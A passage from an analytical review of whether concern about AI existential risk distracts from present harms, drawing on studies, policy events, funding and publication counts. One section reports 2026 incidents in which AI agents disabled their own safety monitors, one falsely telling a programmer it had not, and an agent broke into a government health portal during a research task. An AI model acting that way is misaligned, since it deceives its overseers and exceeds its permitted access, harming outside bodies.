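The critics also changed their case. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) repeated the distraction claim, citing the *Nature* article, but softened it. Crawford and Calo had written in 2016 that fears about the future "are distracting researchers". In 2017 Calo wrote that disproportionate attention to an AI apocalypse "has the potential to distract policymakers" and could discourage investment in research on present effects. He granted that even a remote chance of catastrophe would deserve some attention, and called opportunity cost the strongest argument against giving it too much.

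Calo also doubted the danger itself. He thought it unlikely that a machine could be primitive enough to destroy the world in pursuit of one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet advanced enough to outwit humanity. Dafoe and Russell had already given a reason to think otherwise. They saw the risk in a powerful system pursuing objectives that people had specified badly, and a system can be good at reaching a goal without evaluating whether the goal is sensible.

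After the extinction statement of May 2023, Calo wrote an essay for Undark magazine asking why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". Calo believed most of the signatories were sincere, but saw two ways AI companies could gain. Dealing with bias, lost jobs and energy use would be expensive for them, while they might respond to extinction risk with white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. Talk of extinction also advertises their product, since a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful. Calo's answer to people who asked why society could not deal with both sets of problems was that "money and attention are finite", and that the statement itself had used the word "priority".

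*Nature*'s editors made a related argument that June. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors held that doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and exclude others.

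This charge differs from the one in 2016. Even if every researcher had enough money and time, a few companies could still decide which dangers governments discuss. Replying "We can do both" does not address that, because it leaves open who decides what "both" includes. But a warning can be true even if a company benefits from it. Brauner and Chan pointed out that most signatories were academics outside industry. They also asked for independent audits, public oversight of computing power and a shift in spending from making AI smarter to making it safer, which would cost companies far more than a few workshops.

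In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp give a reason cooperation might fail even among sincere people. They accept that long-term risks are serious, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions, and to how its supporters use expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

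Suppose one programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and another would certainly save 100,000 lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the first saves 8,000 lives on average, so the second is better. But if 10 trillion people might live in the future, the first saves 10 million lives on average, a hundred times as many as the second. Nobody has measured either the number of future people or the reduction in risk. Müller and Spielkamp add that rights and dignity cannot be included in such a calculation, so anyone who starts from it will nearly always put present harms second.

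Baum had conceded something close to this in 2018, writing that the long-term perspective can seem "harsh" and that racial bias in the courts might have little effect on humanity's distant future. But not everyone who fears advanced AI relies on this calculation. Brauner and Chan cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expected AI to surpass human abilities within five to twenty years. A disaster that soon would kill people alive now, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend on counting future generations.

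As evidence of influence, Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship shows that the funder had access, but not that Heinrich neglected discrimination or surveillance because of it.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to test the whole charge. Their paper does not come from a neutral party, because its seven authors include Prunkl and Uuk, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They break the argument into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future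 AI. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

They find the argument "largely unsupported". Investment rose, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better. Executives were prominent, but executives had dominated policy debates in other industries too. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, partly out of concern that it would burden AI companies. That veto does not fit well with Calo's suggestion that existential risk leads to the "easier rules" that companies would love.

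Some of Swoboda and colleagues' evidence gives their case less support. To show that companies attend to present harms, they mention that Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. This is compliance, the after-the-fact repair that Crawford and Calo found inadequate. Swoboda and colleagues also tend to treat a lack of evidence that talk of existential risk had an effect as a reason to think it had none. They do admit some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think does little good.

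### Agents that slipped their controls

A security breach in 2026 was an unplanned test of the argument about shared problems. In June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that it reached both public and non-public files. The government made the breach public in September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays in Canberra as well.

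The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes cases OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. On 3 October an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. It could not say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight.

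These incidents make it hard to maintain Crawford and Calo's contrast between fears about the future and the real risks of deployed systems, because people's ability to keep control of AI had come into question for systems already in use. They do not show that a superintelligence is coming or that any agent wanted to escape. The Medicare agent is the stronger example because it affected a public body outside OpenAI, while the coding agents were working inside the company.

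An agent breaking into a government portal while doing a research task supports Baum's argument, since this is the kind of side effect Baum described in 2016. Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptible agents, from the same year, is relevant to the disabled monitors. Calo's 2023 claim that there was no obvious path from existing models to an AI that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it" looks weaker, although defeating one monitor is far from defeating every effort. Müller and Spielkamp had argued that companies lose nothing in the near term from this kind of risk, because AI either stays under control or makes profits irrelevant. They left out smaller failures, which can anger a government even when they are not catastrophic.

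The incidents also support Crawford and Calo's demand that researchers study systems in use and their effects on everyone involved. An impact assessment like Canada's would not have warned the Australian government, because it covers systems that a department plans to use itself, and this agent belonged to somebody else. The later critics' question about who sets the agenda also applies, because OpenAI was investigating its own agents and Australia had to wait months for the company to tell it what one of them had done.

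## Whether talk of future risk crowded out present harms

The claim that fear of future AI distracts from present harms implies that those harms would have received more attention if people had worried less about the future. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so all the evidence is indirect. Crawford and Calo also wrote that researchers were being distracted, while most of the later studies look at the press, the public or governments.

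### Newspapers and their readers

A good test of press coverage would compare the number of articles about future dangers with the number about present harms, before and after superintelligence became a popular topic. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, did part of this for the years before the *Nature* article. They collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and selected the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes or concerns on a fixed list it expressed.

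Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The workers found 231 mentions of people losing control of AI, which is not many for a subject said to have dominated debate. But the share of AI articles that mentioned this fear had more than tripled since the 1980s, so Crawford and Calo were right about the direction of the trend.

The labels are rough, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if even one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, 81% of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes removed all the incorrect labels but missed 41% of the real cases. They did not run the same check on loss of control, but if the error rate were the same there, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. That alone would not produce a false upward trend unless workers made more mistakes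 on recent articles than on old ones.

The study's list of concerns is a bigger problem for testing the distraction claim. It included lost jobs and weapons but not discrimination or unaccountable decisions, so the study can't show whether fear of losing control got more space than the harms Crawford and Calo cared about. They were also writing about debate on AI's social impacts, which doesn't really include a cheerful article about a chess computer.

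Even if the press did favour doomsday stories, readers might not have worried less about other things. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They cite the *Nature* article as an early expression of the concern that talk of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

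One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style was the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

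The existential headlines did what one would expect to fears of catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
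| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. The only fall was in the second experiment, where participants thought immediate harms would matter less. Its p-value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the fall disappeared in the larger third experiment.

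This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about biased algorithms. But participants gave their ratings just after reading, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, while someone allocating a research budget or a minister with room for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators still open.

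### Governments in 2016 and 2023

In 2016, the American government did not write rules for superintelligence while ignoring the algorithms in its own courts. Its report gave superintelligence little weight in current policy, as many of its workshop speakers had wanted. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes the officials' reasoning, which was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the long-term fears were justified. They thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, while paying for some research on more advanced systems.

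In the public comments that MIRI collected, Stephen Smith, responding for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, responding for another professional group, complained that the media featured science-fiction scenarios and the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". Both agreed with Crawford and Calo about the state of public debate, but neither described it as having unduly influenced the field.

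The fear was much more prominent by 2023. An open letter in March called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the statement on extinction followed in May. Swoboda and colleagues found the distraction argument largely unsupported, relying partly on an analysis of the months that followed. The analysis's author worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those worried about current harms.

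That analysis looked at policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. On policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress from both parties had also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights since June.

The search data are mixed. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that nothing apart from general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and the author admitted that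 this was probably false. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster during the wave of doomsday coverage, perhaps because journalists wanted somebody to argue with the doomsayers.

The environmental comparison settled little about whether concern for future harms takes attention from present ones. Air pollution kills people now, while many of the worst effects of climate change are still to come, but rich countries had made progress on air pollution before they took up climate change.

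The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is evidence that talk of future risk did crowd out present harms. The government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* lists four roundtables on risk. Three were about misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control over them. Only the fourth was about the effects of building such models into society. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it concentrated on speculative risks and left workers out.

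The summit's organisers had explained that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable, but it helps people facing a biased algorithm only if the other bodies address the problem. The summit is therefore decent evidence that concern about future risk shaped one important agenda, but weak evidence that present harms were neglected overall.

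### The British institute that stopped working on bias

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government said in a press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in a statement to Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the institute had always had, and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

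Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, disagreed. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had committed to tackling a range of harms through its AI institute, and that it was now unclear whether anybody would. The two accounts could both be true, since bias may never have been central to that institute's work, but the government had now publicly ruled it out.

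The government cited crime and national security as its reasons for ending the institute's work on discrimination. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse, which would look at how people use AI to make images of child abuse. Fraud and abuse are present harms, so the change does not clearly fit the distraction claim, even though the institute was set up because of worries about advanced AI. AI Now, the research institute that had published the proposal for impact assessments, saw the change as a turn towards defence.

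In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The government therefore kept one speculative risk, loss of control, and several present ones, but dropped discrimination. A defender of Crawford and Calo could say that years of talk about catastrophe had made discrimination look minor by comparison. A simpler explanation is that a government promoting AI as a source of growth and security found arguments about bias politically awkward. The published documents don't show which explanation is right.

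### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

Chatbots had become the main source of complaints about present harm by October 2026, when eight American states sued OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans. The states accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August.

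The suits also cover agents that slipped out of control. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's complaint, which lists "lost loved ones", cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence. Idaho's lawyers evidently did not think that mentioning collapse would distract a judge from teenagers' deaths. They wanted to make OpenAI look reckless, and both accusations help do that. However, a complaint is a list of accusations, and adding another takes little effort.

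Congress focused on the most advanced models. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer described three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so states could keep protecting users. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, which could help victims of a runaway agent well before any AI threatens humanity.

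The lawsuits and bills together make it hard to argue that American officials had to choose between protecting chatbot users and preventing catastrophe. But they mostly leave out the people Crawford and Calo's article describes. The states are suing under consumer protection law, and a defendant given a risk score or a Chicago resident on a police list never bought anything from the company that made the software. European rules for such systems would cover people in similar positions, but the EU has postponed those rules. Nobody has shown that fear of superintelligence caused this neglect. Showing that would require finding bills on courts, credit or policing that lawmakers dropped in order to work on frontier models.

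### Money

Public data on funding are limited, though funding should be the easiest thing to measure. Testing whether money for AI safety displaced money for AI ethics would require yearly totals for both fields from before 2016 until now, preferably broken down by funder. If Krakovna was right that the two fields had separate donors, grants for AI ethics should not have fallen when grants for AI safety rose.

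The existing figures cover a few American organisations, and none go back to 2016. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised its yearly support from about $114,000 to $443,000. The foundation also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but did not say over how many years.

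These grants show that funding did not suddenly collapse after the doomsday coverage of 2023. A slower shift is still possible, because foundations can take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities. Without the talk of extinction, the grants might have been larger, or they might have been smaller, since that talk made AI a fashionable cause. The grants are also not evidence about company budgets or government research money.

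### Researchers' time

Crawford and Calo's actual claim, which was about researchers, is the hardest to test. The best evidence would show who left the study of deployed systems for AI safety, and what new AI safety researchers would have studied otherwise. Counts of papers are available, but they are a poor substitute.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, and ethics papers from 318 to 1,213. Shares are more useful than counts here because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, and ethics from 4.6% to 6.0%.

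Silva and Oduro, who are critics of AI safety, argue that the field has overshadowed ethics and ignores racism. They found that only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But their own counts do not show ethics shrinking as safety grew. The closest they come to showing displacement is at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025. That drop might have had causes unrelated to safety, such as the surge in papers on language models.

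The counts begin four years after the *Nature* article, so they can't test it directly, but they make its claim about researchers look doubtful. In 2020 ethics papers outnumbered safety papers by more than nine to one at these conferences, and the safety field was probably no bigger in 2016. Some safety researchers published elsewhere, including at institutes such as MIRI, but a field that small could hardly have drawn many people away from studying deployed systems.

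The 2025 figures need more careful interpretation, because few of the papers counted as "safety" are about superintelligence. Most are about how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 are about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

Most ethics papers are also not what Crawford and Calo had in mind. Only 4.8% of them, about 200 papers in six years, use evidence from deployed systems. 27 are mainly about surveillance and policing, and 25 about AI in the public sector. The real total is higher, because sociologists and lawyers often publish in journals, which Silva and Oduro did not count. Still, about 91% of the papers at these conferences were confirmed as neither safety nor ethics. If something kept computer scientists from studying how AI works out in courts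 and hospitals, the rest of machine learning is a more likely cause than AI safety because it is so much larger.

All these totals depend on how papers are classified. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety and counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro compared this set with their own and found that, of the papers in both that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, they had classed only 27% the same way.

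Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The two fields rarely discuss each other, either. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers, and it classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other side. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, so researchers have not spent much time on the quarrel itself.

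This separation fits Krakovna's view that the two fields attract different people. But it would look the same if students who would otherwise have gone into ethics were choosing safety before they had published anything. A student who might have studied police algorithms in 2016 but chose language model safety in 2024 never appears in the ethics count, so isn't counted as a loss. Finding such students would require asking new safety researchers what else they had considered working on, and whether funding, jobs or fear of catastrophe changed their minds.
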